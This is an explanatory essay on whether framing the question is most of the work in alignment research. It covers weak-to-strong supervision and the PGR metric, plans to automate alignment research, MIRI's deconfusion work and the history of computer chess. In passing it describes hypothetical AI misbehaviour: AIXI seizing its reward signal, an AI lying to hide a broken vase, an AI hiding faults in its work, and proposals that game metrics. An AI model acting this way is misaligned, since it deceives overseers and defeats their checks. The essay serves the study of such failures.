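# Is problem formulation most of the work in alignment research?

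## What it means to formulate an alignment problem

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and on checking that they do. Much of it is experimental. For example, a researcher trains a language model in a new way, then tests whether it deceives people less often or follows instructions more faithfully. Other parts are closer to philosophy. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a metric improved. In normal science, people judge whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, experiments and proofs don't settle much, so people have to think the matter through. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and some of it as conceptual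 research, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

Problem formulation means turning a vague concern into a question precise enough that people can tell whether an answer is right. It produces a written task statement that sets out what the solver starts with, what the solver must produce, and how a judge will tell success from failure. Execution is everything afterwards, including ideas for solutions, proofs, code, experiments and analysis. Some alignment researchers hold that formulation is most of the work. Their view matters in practice because leading AI companies intend to hand much of the research to AI systems.

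### The plan to automate the research

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), an early public version of this plan, announced a new team with a four-year deadline and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align much smarter systems step by step. Carlsmith gives the main reason for wanting this, which is that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI labour speeds up the building of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people, they will probably run out of time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe the plan as a chain in which each generation of AI research agents works with people on aligning the next. These agents propose ideas, run experiments and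 report results with little human help, and people hand over more of the research as the agents improve.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure covers all research, not alignment alone. OpenAI also said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could choose its own research questions. Reaching that goal would roughly mean going from automating execution to automating formulation as well.

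An agent that carries out well-defined tasks still needs someone to define them. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists what would go wrong if people simply asked a very capable AI to "solve alignment": they would have no grounds for trusting it, the request would be too abstract to convey what they want, and they would struggle to recognise a good plan unless they had already thought hard about how to measure plans. The last two are failures of formulation. The post proposes that researchers write down a large set of well-scoped empirical projects, along with metrics robust enough to sort thousands of AI-generated proposals, some of which may be attempts to game the metric. It suggests that researchers in some fields should spend a meaningful part of their time writing proposals instead of carrying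 them out.

### From a worry to a score

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how to formulate an alignment problem. The worry is that people will have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Developers have mainly steered language models by having people rate the models' answers and then reinforcing the behaviour that earns high ratings. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues point out that this works well when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. But if a model wrote a million lines of extremely complicated code, the raters could not reliably tell whether the code followed the user's wishes or was safe to run. The researchers therefore ask, "how can weak supervisors control models much smarter than them?"

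In 2023 that question came with no obvious experiment. Researchers had no models much smarter than people to try things on. Most earlier work, by Burns and colleagues' account, had either met the difficulty head-on but stayed with theory and toy problems, or had studied people supervising the models of the day, where the difficulty did not yet bite. Burns and colleagues, who were at OpenAI, made a substitution: they put a small, weak model in the place of the human. The problem became weak-to-strong supervision, that is, training a stronger model with only a weaker model's judgements. Anyone with two models of different strength can study it. The procedure has three steps:

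1. Fine-tune a small model (train it further) on examples with correct answers, then have it label fresh examples. Its labels will contain mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those flawed labels.
3. Fine-tune the same large model separately on correct answers, to find out how well it can do under perfect supervision.

The result of the second step is not obvious in advance. The large model might learn to imitate its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes, and it would do so if it had unlimited training data and fit the flawed labels closely. But a large model has usually learned a good deal about the task from its original training, so the weak labels may only need to show it which task people want done. In that case, it can outperform its teacher.

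To say how far the student gets, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's score, "ceiling" is the score of the large model trained on correct answers, and "method" is the score of the student, which is the large model trained with the technique being tested. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 points. A technique that brings the student to 64.6% has closed 4.6 points of the gap, so its PGR is 4.6 / 20 = 0.23. A technique that brings the student to 79.4% has closed 19.4 points, for a PGR of 0.97. A student that copies its teacher stays at 60%, for a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

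The percentages in this example are invented, but the two PGR values are real. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a best PGR of 0.23 for two human researchers and 0.97 for a team of AI agents. That comparison required a complete task statement, which shows how specific the problem had become. The solver starts with two small openly available models (a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion), working code for several earlier methods, and a set of chat answers to classify, with the correct labels removed. The solver must produce predictions for test examples it has not trained on, and a remote server that holds the right answers returns a PGR. Wen and colleagues call such a task outcome-gradable, meaning that a machine can score any proposed solution.

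The aim had also shifted a little. Burns and colleagues mostly wanted to know how strong models generalise from weak labels, and whether simple methods could improve on that. Wen and colleagues accept any method that draws out the strong model's ability, even if it doesn't rely on generalisation, which makes the problem partly one of getting the highest score.

### What the choices left out

Other researchers could have made each of these choices differently, and each choice left out part of the original worry. For example, a small model stands in for the human supervisor, but its mistakes may differ in kind from those people will make when they supervise something smarter than themselves. Burns and colleagues add that a future superhuman model will probably represent human behavior very well internally, so it could easily copy its human supervisors, including their errors. The strong models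 in the experiments may not represent a small model's habits nearly as well, so blind imitation may be easier to avoid in the experiments than in the situation they are meant to simulate.

The choice of data was restricted too, because calculating PGR requires a ceiling, and measuring the ceiling requires correct answers. The experiments can therefore only use questions that people can already answer, whereas the worry is about questions they cannot. The choice of data also mattered a great deal to the results. Burns and colleagues used 22 sets of language classification tasks, chess puzzles, and the human preference data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on the language tasks, but the usual figure on the preference data was about a tenth. The preference data come closest of the three to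 how developers align models, and a team that had used only the language tasks would have reached a much more optimistic conclusion.

Formulation also involved details that look minor. Wen and colleagues built one test in which the solver judges whether a piece of code is correct. They balanced correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess the answer from the difficulty alone.

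Their choice of models was a compromise between realism and speed. They wanted a wide gap between teacher and student, a teacher that did better than chance, and models small enough that each training run took under two hours. Some approaches, including those that use reinforcement learning, mostly failed on models this small, though they might work on more capable ones. The task statement thus put some possible solutions at a disadvantage before the search began. The models were also all trained on human writing, so their training data already included examples of people performing at the level the experiment tries to elicit. Burns and colleagues warn that the training data may contain no such examples of superhuman knowledge, and that this knowledge may be harder to elicit.

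The metric, PGR, is a measurable proxy for good supervision of a smarter system, which nobody can measure directly. It is relative to the ceiling, so in the worked example a perfect score of 1 still leaves one answer in five wrong. When the underlying score is plain accuracy, PGR also counts every error equally, so a student that fails on the few questions where failure would be dangerous gets the same score as one that fails on as many trivial ones. PGR is also unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is narrow. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, an error of one percentage point in measuring the student changes PGR by 0.05. If the ceiling were 62%, the same error would change it by 0.5.

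The formulation is still useful. Burns and colleagues said it removed one of the main mismatches in earlier work and that others remained. It has also proved reusable. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists three areas of alignment research where PGR can measure progress, and names other measures for other areas, such as automated audits for models already in use. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce faults like deception and sycophancy. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score it closed, which is a measure closely related to PGR. They could do so because other researchers had already built public benchmarks for those faults.

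Large parts of the field have no single objective measure of success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, says that the team deliberately chose a problem that such a measure made unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are less neat. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria of success and competent judges may disagree on it, and crisp if the opposite is true. In these terms, the work from the first worry to the remote server was an attempt to derive a crisp task from a fuzzy one.

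### Two halves of the claim, three senses of "most"

People who say that formulation is most of the work in alignment research usually make two claims. The first is that most of the work worth doing happens before the task is stated, and the second is that what remains afterward is easy. These claims are independent, since someone can believe that finding the right question is the larger achievement and still expect the answer to take decades.

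Whether formulation is most of the work, and whether the rest is easy, makes a large difference to the plan to automate alignment research. If both are true, agents given a list of precise tasks do only the easy part, and progress still depends on the few people who can write such lists. If formulation is most of the work but the rest is hard, agents take over difficult and valuable work, though people still hold the scarcer skill. If formulation is a modest share of the work and the rest is easy for machines, a fairly short list of well-stated tasks would advance the field considerably.

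"Most of the work" can mean most of the time, and there is some testimony against the claim in that sense. *Alignment is not solved* reports that its author's team spends only a very small fraction of its alignment research time on decisions that rest on research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. But taste is not the same as formulation. Balancing the answers in a coding test, for example, is part of writing the task statement, and it takes many hours but little taste. The share of time spent on formulation also changes with the tools. If agents write the code and run the experiments, the people who remain will spend more of their day on formulation even if it has become no harder.

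"Most of the work" can also mean most of the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, writes that designing benchmarks and metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. This is a judgement from experience, without a measurement to support it, and it is hard to say how difficulty should be measured. Possible measures include how few people can do the work, how often attempts fail, and how late machines learn to do it, but these could give different results.

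"Most of the work" can also mean the part that most determines whether the result matters. Bowkis and colleagues observe that a flaw in a metric passes into all the later research that optimises against it. In this sense, a quick and easy step can matter more than everything after it. Someone could have thought of substituting a small model for a human supervisor in an afternoon, but what we can learn from any PGR score about supervising smarter systems depends on whether that substitution was sound. Later sections treat time, difficulty and consequence separately, because evidence about one is little help in judging the other two.

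## The case that finding the right question is most of the work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published its first alignment research agenda in 2014, spent years on questions that looked remote from any working AI system, such as how a system should reason about a larger world that contains it. Nate Soares (2018), in an update that MIRI staff wrote together, expected most outsiders to find the institute's work academic at best. MIRI wanted to clear up confusion about ideas like "alignment", so that whoever eventually built very capable AI could see what problem they faced. It did not expect its results to show directly how to build a well-aligned AI.

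### Deconfusion

MIRI's word for this is deconfusion. Soares defines it, roughly, as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and gives infinity as an example. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. Soares could not resolve this at ten and thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 could not have either. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor found a way to compare infinite collections by pairing off their members. Adding eight items to the front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a list that still pairs off exactly with the original, so the two are the same size. But taking one infinite collection away from another can leave eight items, none, or infinitely many, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer and the subtraction that gave 8 = 0 is invalid. By twenty,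 Soares could think clearly about infinity without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because one person can pass deconfusion on to another.

Soares also draws on the history of physics and mathematics. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects, guided by an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in what Soares counts as three lines of mathematics. Archimedes solved some of the problems of calculus almost two thousand years before calculus became a method students could learn. Soares argues that both fields began to advance quickly only when researchers could communicate the ideas accurately.

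These examples show how valuable a good formulation can be. They are weaker evidence of how much of the work it is, since Faraday and Archimedes got their results without one. They are also all successes. Soares does not count failed attempts to clarify a topic, so we cannot tell from the examples how often such work succeeds.

In 2018, Soares thought that even specialists were still confused about AI. He found that he had to take care to explain "optimization" or "aiming" without talking nonsense. He also gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Intuitively, AlphaGo won't take over the world, however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about a Go board. Some alignment difficulties therefore seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It doesn't require a literally correct description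 of the universe, since ancient people reasoned well without any idea that equations describe the world. Perhaps the system has to contain a small model of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a board position does not. Soares has no answer and suspects that the questions themselves are confused. In this context he wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", which people often take as the motto of the view. The same sentence goes on to say that people are still confused about how to name the alignment problem.

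"Half" is a figure of speech, but MIRI's position is stronger in that it treats this work as necessary. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the reasons people had given for this kind of research. In their reconstruction of the deconfusion argument, becoming less confused about agency helps people align AI systems, and there is no hope of aligning them without it. The argument does not require a finished theory, because being much less confused may be enough. Rice and Manheim distinguish it from two more ambitious arguments, in which the research should yield a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, or to predict roughly what any agent will do. They add that supporters have sometimes mixed these arguments or left it unclear which one they were making. All three are claims about what is necessary, but a necessary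 step may be a small part of the work or nearly all of it, and the deconfusion argument does not settle which.

### The test of unlimited computing power

MIRI's researchers tested for this kind of confusion by asking how one would solve the problem with unlimited computing power. Someone who can't describe any program that would work, even on an impossibly large computer, does not yet understand what the work consists of. Someone who can may still be decades away from a program that runs on a real computer, as happened with chess. They thought the field was confused about alignment by this test, because nobody knew how to write a program that would be a well-behaved AI even with unlimited computing power.

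The test is closely connected to the idea of a task statement. If a task statement includes a mechanical rule for judging answers, and a correct answer exists, an unlimited computer can solve the task without ingenuity by listing every possible answer, shortest first, and applying the rule to each until one passes. If people could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, they are probably missing the rule. Nobody has written a rule that a machine could apply to judge whether something is "an AI that does what people want".

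One partial success shows what MIRI hoped to gain. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter specified an idealised agent called AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and chooses the actions that will bring it the most reward. The agent is separate from its world except for the information it receives and the actions it takes. Because the specification is exact, critics could show that such an agent would try to seize control of its own reward signal, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else. The specification also made it clear that nobody had a program that would work, even with unlimited computing power, for an agent that is part of the world and so can take drugs or drop an anvil on its own head.

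A researcher can cheat on the test by simplifying the problem until the confusing part is gone. Another way to cheat is to write a formula for everything that is already clear and add one symbol for the rest, such as "the value of any effects on the agent's own hardware", without saying how to calculate it. MIRI's researchers regarded a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign of either.

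A more serious limit is that people can build things without passing the test. Developers used people's ratings to train language models to give helpful answers, though nobody had written a rule for what makes an answer helpful. Soares accepts the general point, and it is part of the worry. Evolution produced human intelligence through trial and error alone. It selected for the spread of genes, yet the resulting humans use birth control. On this view, developers can build very capable AI without clear concepts, but they cannot count on it to pursue the goal they trained it for. The test therefore matters most to those who already think trial and error will fail for the most capable systems, and less to those who expect developers to notice and correct their mistakes along the way.

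### What has to be true for a problem to make sense

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses an example about hens to explain why the alignment problem is so hard to state. A farmer wants the newest hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. To state this goal precisely, we have to say what a pecking order is. In real flocks, if hen A pecks hen B and hen B pecks hen C, then A generally pecks C rather than the reverse. The hens therefore fit into a single line, where each pecks only those below her, and the third hen is the one that exactly two others peck.

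Now suppose that in a flock of three, A pecks B, B pecks C and C pecks A. Exactly one hen pecks each of them, so by the same rule all three are second. The farmer's goal no longer makes sense, rather than just being harder to achieve. It depends on hens forming a line, and whether they do is an empirical question. The line need only be approximate, since a few loops in a large flock would do little harm. If loops were everywhere, the farmer could try to change the hens' behaviour, or go back to the reason for wanting the new hen in third place and look for another way to satisfy it.

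Wentworth argues that most of the work of stating a problem precisely is spelling out the patterns that the problem takes for granted. This is easy for hens, which people understand fairly well. It is much harder for AI systems and human minds, because people have to guess at the patterns just to say what they are trying to do.

"Human values" is the main example. Alignment researchers who want AI to serve human values usually do not mean what people say they want, what they choose, or how much dopamine their brains release. So what do they mean? Wentworth starts from three observations:

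- Something like a reward signal shapes what people value over their lives.
- Most people nevertheless don't pursue the signal for its own sake. They avoid heroin, for instance, and are glad to avoid it.
- People come to value things that did not exist when humans evolved, such as sports cars.

Wentworth knows of only one kind of model that fits all three, in which the brain treats reward as evidence about what is valuable and tries to explain it by assigning values to things in the world. If reward keeps turning up around sports cars and nothing else accounts for it, the brain infers that sports cars are valuable. A person's values are the assignments the brain is trying to work out, and reward is only noisy evidence of them. If real brains work quite differently, "human values" in Wentworth's sense may refer to nothing, just as "third place" refers to nothing in a flock whose pecking order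 is full of loops. Wentworth thinks the model is roughly right and should be testable, but calls it hand-wavy and says rigorous research on such patterns is sparse.

Whether a more modest goal has a clear meaning also depends on facts. Some researchers would settle at first for a corrigible AI, meaning roughly one that keeps people informed and lets them correct it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, illustrates one version of this with an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It could tell the owner, clear up without a word, make a weak attempt to hide the damage, or buy an identical vase and tell elaborate lies. The owner would be content with the first, less content with the next two, and delighted with the last, having noticed nothing. Christiano conjectures that the behaviour people rate highly falls into two separate groups, one honest and one thoroughly deceptive,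 with poorly rated behaviour in between. If he is right, "corrigible" has a clear meaning because it names the honest group, but it would lose this meaning if the groups shaded into each other.

The argument makes a good case that stating the alignment problem takes scientific work as well as careful wording. It is less clear that people need a precise statement before they can make progress. In Wentworth's example, people had a basically correct instinct about pecking orders for centuries before anyone measured them, and they presumably managed their flocks well enough. Wentworth uses this history to argue that alignment researchers should trust their intuitions while the theory is poor, but it can just as well support working on present systems first and leaving the definitions for later.

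### The client who doesn't know what to ask for

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that people who cannot state the problem would fail if they relied on a more capable AI to state it for them. The essay begins with a comedy video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat sheet, no more than two lines can all be perpendicular to each other, and green ink cannot draw red lines. The expert tries to explain this, but the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

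Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position. A well-meaning expert might guess wrong about what the client needs, and each might believe the other has understood when neither has. A less scrupulous expert might hand over something that looks right and hide its faults. The client might not even find an expert, because it takes some expertise to tell experts from confident people who know nothing. Similarly, if human raters can't tell expert reasoning about alignment from reasoning that only sounds expert, they will reward both during training.

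Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. Colleagues inspect the model's inner workings and correctly report that it is not trying to deceive anyone, so their manager decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan will work. This mistake applies to a model that merely continues text, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler. Such mistakes are dangerous because the people making them do not know it, and so cannot correct them through trial and error.

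Better software would help a little. Wentworth recalls a story about an aeroplane whose pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land, because the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical. Someone fixed the problem by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But whoever designs such a fix has to know which mistake to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to hand over alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, especially its difficult parts. Even a little more knowledge helps a client ask somewhat better questions.

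A reviewer replied that the post neglects the main hope of those who want to hand alignment research over to AI, which is that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. The reviewer argued that the world would look very different if this were mostly false, because even someone who had fully solved alignment would be unable to convince others, since the correct solution would be no more persuasive than a wrong one. The reviewer did not think this made handing over the research safe. A company could train an AI to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but could not easily confirm that the training carried over to alignment research, and an overconfident company might follow overconfident advice. The reviewer concluded that a sufficiently cautious company, moving one step at a time, might get some use out of the approach. *Training AI to do alignment research* argues against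 a more pessimistic view, which is that grading research may be only slightly easier than producing it, because an AI could make reasonable points that the graders have no way to judge.

Another reader objected that the argument proves too much, since most office work consists of people doing thinking for others who could not do it themselves. No one person could design an iPhone or an airliner, yet both work. Wentworth answered that such arrangements usually succeed because the person giving the order could have done the work, or because the product is so standardised that other experts notice mistakes. As an example of failure, Wentworth described an uncle with a septic business who paid for a simple app to keep track of customers and got a mess. Another reader pointed out that a person needn't be able to program to see that an app is slow and full of bugs. Wentworth agreed that the uncle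 had noticed, but said he could not identify a competent programmer in advance or afford to pay one after another until he found one.

A client can manage without expertise if they can tell whether the finished product works, as they can with a phone by making a call. Much of alignment has no such check, because a system that deceives its makers well may look just like one that doesn't. The client argument is therefore strongest where nobody has a reliable test, and fairly weak for tasks such as the one Wen and colleagues gave their agents, where a server returned a score.

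Another objection is that the argument applies equally to human research. If people are too confused to recognise a good solution from an AI, they are also too confused to recognise one from a colleague or find one themselves. One participant in the discussion said that if today's researchers could succeed given much more time, they would also have a reasonable chance of succeeding with many AI systems of roughly human ability, but acknowledged that this might not hold if, for instance, later research required skills that today's researchers lack. Wentworth answered that people who study alignment now will become better able to hand it over later, while those who wait for an AI to explain it will understand it no better than they do now.

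That answer seems right, but the argument now supports doing alignment research before and during automation, which many people who plan to automate the research agree with. It also means the bottleneck includes more than problem formulation. A client with enough understanding can ask the right question, follow an explanation and notice a weak step in a proof, so only some of that understanding goes into the task statement.

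### A forecast from 2026

Soares and Wentworth argue from examples. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), a note about where a research team should put its effort, starts instead from the tools available at the time. According to Africa, five properties determine how soon AI can take over a research task: how easily people can check the result, how well they have specified the task, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields the task combines. These properties tend to go together, and Africa uses them to divide research into four categories.

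| Category | Examples | Africa's expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Running a standard test on a new model; proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Almost full automation of most alignment-relevant tasks within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work within a field | Designing a new test for sycophancy; finding out what part of a neural network represents | Steady gains, perhaps slower in theory than in experiments |
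| C. Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" exactly enough to test for it | About a twofold gain from using AI as a sparring partner, but no step change within 18 months |
| D. Conceptual and strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions are worth pursuing | Help at the margins; probably the last to go |

Category C is close to what this report calls problem formulation. One of Africa's examples is the "persona" of a language model, the character it seems to adopt in conversation. Researchers could define a persona as a state that the model tends to return to, as a hidden variable that explains many of its answers, or as a cluster in its internal activity. Each definition would lead to different experiments. An AI can suggest twenty definitions, but Africa does not expect it to replace the person who judges which one captures the original concern.

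Africa's most direct evidence is that the team states explicitly, in three of its five research agendas, that it has not found the right crisp questions. From this and conversations with people at AI companies, Africa concludes that the main bottleneck is formalisation and strategic judgement, and recommends that the field stop funding people mainly to carry out specified work. The evidence is modest, since it comes from five agendas in one team, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence about formalisation "thin" and asks whether anyone knows of a good benchmark. Africa also describes category D as the team's core function, so the forecast implies that the team's own work will be automated last. The forecast may still be right, but people often overestimate how hard they are to replace.

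Africa tentatively expected AI to take over well-specified mathematics 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. Progress in mathematics was still fast. When Africa wrote the note, the best model scored 37.5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, up from about 10% a few months earlier. FrontierMath supplies the questions, so this rise supports Africa's claim that execution is becoming much easier but is almost no evidence about formalisation. The 18 months Africa gave for formalisation and research taste end in September 2027.

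Formulating the question can become a bottleneck even if it is a small share of the work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project takes ten weeks, two for formulating the question and eight for everything else. Formulation is then a fifth of the work. If AI agents do the other eight weeks' work in two days, or 0.4 of a working week, the project takes 2.4 weeks and formulation accounts for 83% of it, though the question is no harder to find. Making the agents infinitely fast would now save only another 0.4 weeks, whereas the twofold gain that Africa expects from an AI sparring partner would save a whole week. This is why Africa expects researchers with good judgement to become more valuable as execution takes less effort. That reasoning would hold even if formulation had always been a small and fairly easy part of research.

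### The argument step by step

Together, these authors supply the material for an argument that none of them makes in full:

1. People cannot hand over a research task and trust the result unless they can say what would count as success.
2. For the central parts of alignment, nobody can yet say this, because terms such as "optimisation" and "human values" are still confused.
3. Making the terms precise depends on facts about minds and AI systems that researchers have not established.
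4. A more capable AI does not remove the difficulty, because people who cannot state the problem will also struggle to recognise a good answer.
5. When a task does have a precise statement, AI systems can do the rest more and more cheaply.
6. Finding and stating the right questions is therefore most of the work that remains.

Soares argues that the terms are confused and that clearing them up is half the battle. Other work remains, and MIRI itself planned to write software and hire engineers to test its intuitions. In the claim about hens and human values, Wentworth says that most of the work of stating a problem goes into describing the patterns behind it, but doesn't compare stating the problem with solving it. In the argument about the client, Wentworth expects human understanding to be the main bottleneck in handing research to AI, which is a prediction about one way of doing the research.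 Africa says that formalisation is the bottleneck for most of one team's agendas at a time when execution is rapidly getting cheaper.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that AI systems can easily do whatever remains once the problem is stated. Soares and Wentworth do not make that claim in these arguments, and Africa makes it with confidence only for category A, where someone has already specified the method as well as the goal. Category B also contains work that comes after the question. Africa's example is Google DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge so that people can supervise answers they could not check alone. A very strong team with access to automation still made slow progress. It found, for example, that its jurors judged too much alike and that it needed benchmarks and datasets to improve against. The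 missing benchmarks were arguably a failure of formulation, but the trouble with the juries was an obstacle the team had not foreseen when it took up the problem.

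## The case that a clear statement is where the work begins

Some researchers would expect trouble like the debate team's in any problem worth solving. They value a clear statement because it makes further work possible, and they think most of the insight comes during that work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) support the first point in *Position*. They study adversarial machine learning, in which researchers attack AI models and try to defend them. They argue that when a problem is well defined, people can measure progress, compare methods and build on earlier results. A clear statement also lets researchers outside the original team join in. Weak-to-strong supervision, for example, gives every team the same score to compare.

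Researchers also already have plenty to work on. Wen and colleagues open their account of automated research by saying that people are the bottleneck in alignment, because the field has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. Well-specified problems take researchers' time away from the vaguer and riskier work that most needs human judgement, so Wen and colleagues want agents to take over those problems.

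This can be true even though Africa's team had not found the right crisp questions for three of its five agendas, because a direction is much less specific than a task statement. "Detect lying from a model's internal activity" is a direction, but a researcher who takes it up still has to choose the model, collect examples of lies and decide what counts as detecting one. A field can therefore have hundreds of directions and very few questions that an outsider could start on immediately. Wen and colleagues also write that evaluation design, which is a large part of formulation, is becoming the main bottleneck. Their remark about directions is one team's impression and isn't based on a count, but it is some evidence that the field does not lack ideas about what to study.

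The histories of three problems show how much work can remain after people state a problem clearly. Researchers eventually solved one, developed a widely used method from another, and made slow progress on the third.

### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

In the 1830s, an exhibitor called Maelzel showed American audiences the Turk, a wooden figure that played chess. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that someone was hiding inside, partly from watching closely how the figure moved. Its shoulder stirred about two seconds before its arm did. If the opponent took back a move in that interval, the arm stayed still, so someone inside could evidently see the board.

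Poe also argued that no machine could play chess. In a calculation, each step follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out, as in Charles Babbage's calculating engine. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the last, because the opponent may do anything. Poe considered this a mathematical proof. In the same essay, which the Southern Literary Messenger printed in April 1836, he added that a true machine would never lose, because a machine that wins every game is in principle no harder to build than one that wins a single game.

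Poe had a clear problem. The rules of chess fix the starting position, the legal moves and what counts as checkmate, which is everything a task statement needs. But he had no idea how a machine could choose between moves.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, supplied one. The machine goes through each of its legal moves, then each possible reply, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks what is best for itself. The opponent's freedom, which Poe thought made machine chess impossible, only adds branches to the search. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves has about 10^120 lines. At a million lines a second, the first move would take more than 10^90 years.

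Shannon therefore changed the goal to a machine that plays about as well as a good human, since perfect play was out of reach and merely legal play was trivial. The machine would look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reached with a rough formula, in which a queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for things like weak pawns. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first move.

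Shannon expected such a machine to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which takes over 16 minutes per move at a million a second. The machine might also stop searching halfway through an exchange of queens and score the position as a queen ahead. Shannon suggested scoring only quiet positions and exploring only promising moves, as strong players do. In one experiment, a chess master considered just 44 positions before choosing a move. But Shannon did not know how to pick the promising moves reliably, and wrote that much experimental and theoretical work remained.

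One of the ideas still to come was alpha-beta pruning, which saves work without changing the answer. Suppose White has found the move worth +1 and is examining the second move. As soon as the program finds a reply that brings White down to −7, it can drop that move, since Black's other replies could only make it worse for White. With 30 moves in every position, a full search three moves deep for each side scores 30^6, or 729 million, positions. If the program happens to try the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about 54,000. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, recalled thinking of the method in 1956 when he heard about a chess program that didn't use it. He said that the people who devised the method had not treated it as important at the time.

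IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. *Deep Blue* (2001), by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, lists several earlier ideas that it relied on. For example, the machine kept a table of positions it had already searched, so that it did not repeat the search when a different order of moves led to the same position. It had 480 special-purpose chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. The team then decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the scoring formula, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Some of the new features addressed specific mistakes in the games against Kasparov, so the team could hardly have listed them before playing.

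New ideas account for only part of the progress over the 47 years, because computers also became enormously faster. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes Deep Blue's algorithms as simple by today's standards and attributes its strength to computing power. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* estimates, with low confidence, that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware across six fields, including chess. New ideas would then account for a third to a half of the progress. But better ideas could have replaced much of the hardware, and people were still finding important ones after Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, the world champion. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports an estimate that Stockfish 8, a much later program, would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994.

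Execution took nearly all of the time spent on computer chess and accounted for most of the difficulty, though some of that difficulty was in making faster chips. The choice of problem still greatly affected what the result was worth. Shannon hoped that chess would help people build machines for more useful tasks, such as translation and logical deduction. After Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy complained that the field had behaved like geneticists who spend decades breeding fruit flies for racing and end up with some science but mainly very fast flies. Researchers had pursued the stated goal, winning at chess, and learned less about intelligence than McCarthy had hoped.

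### Learning what people prefer

The second history is much closer to alignment. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so someone has to write a reward function that scores its behaviour. Nobody knows how to write a good one for scrambling an egg. An approximate formula often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

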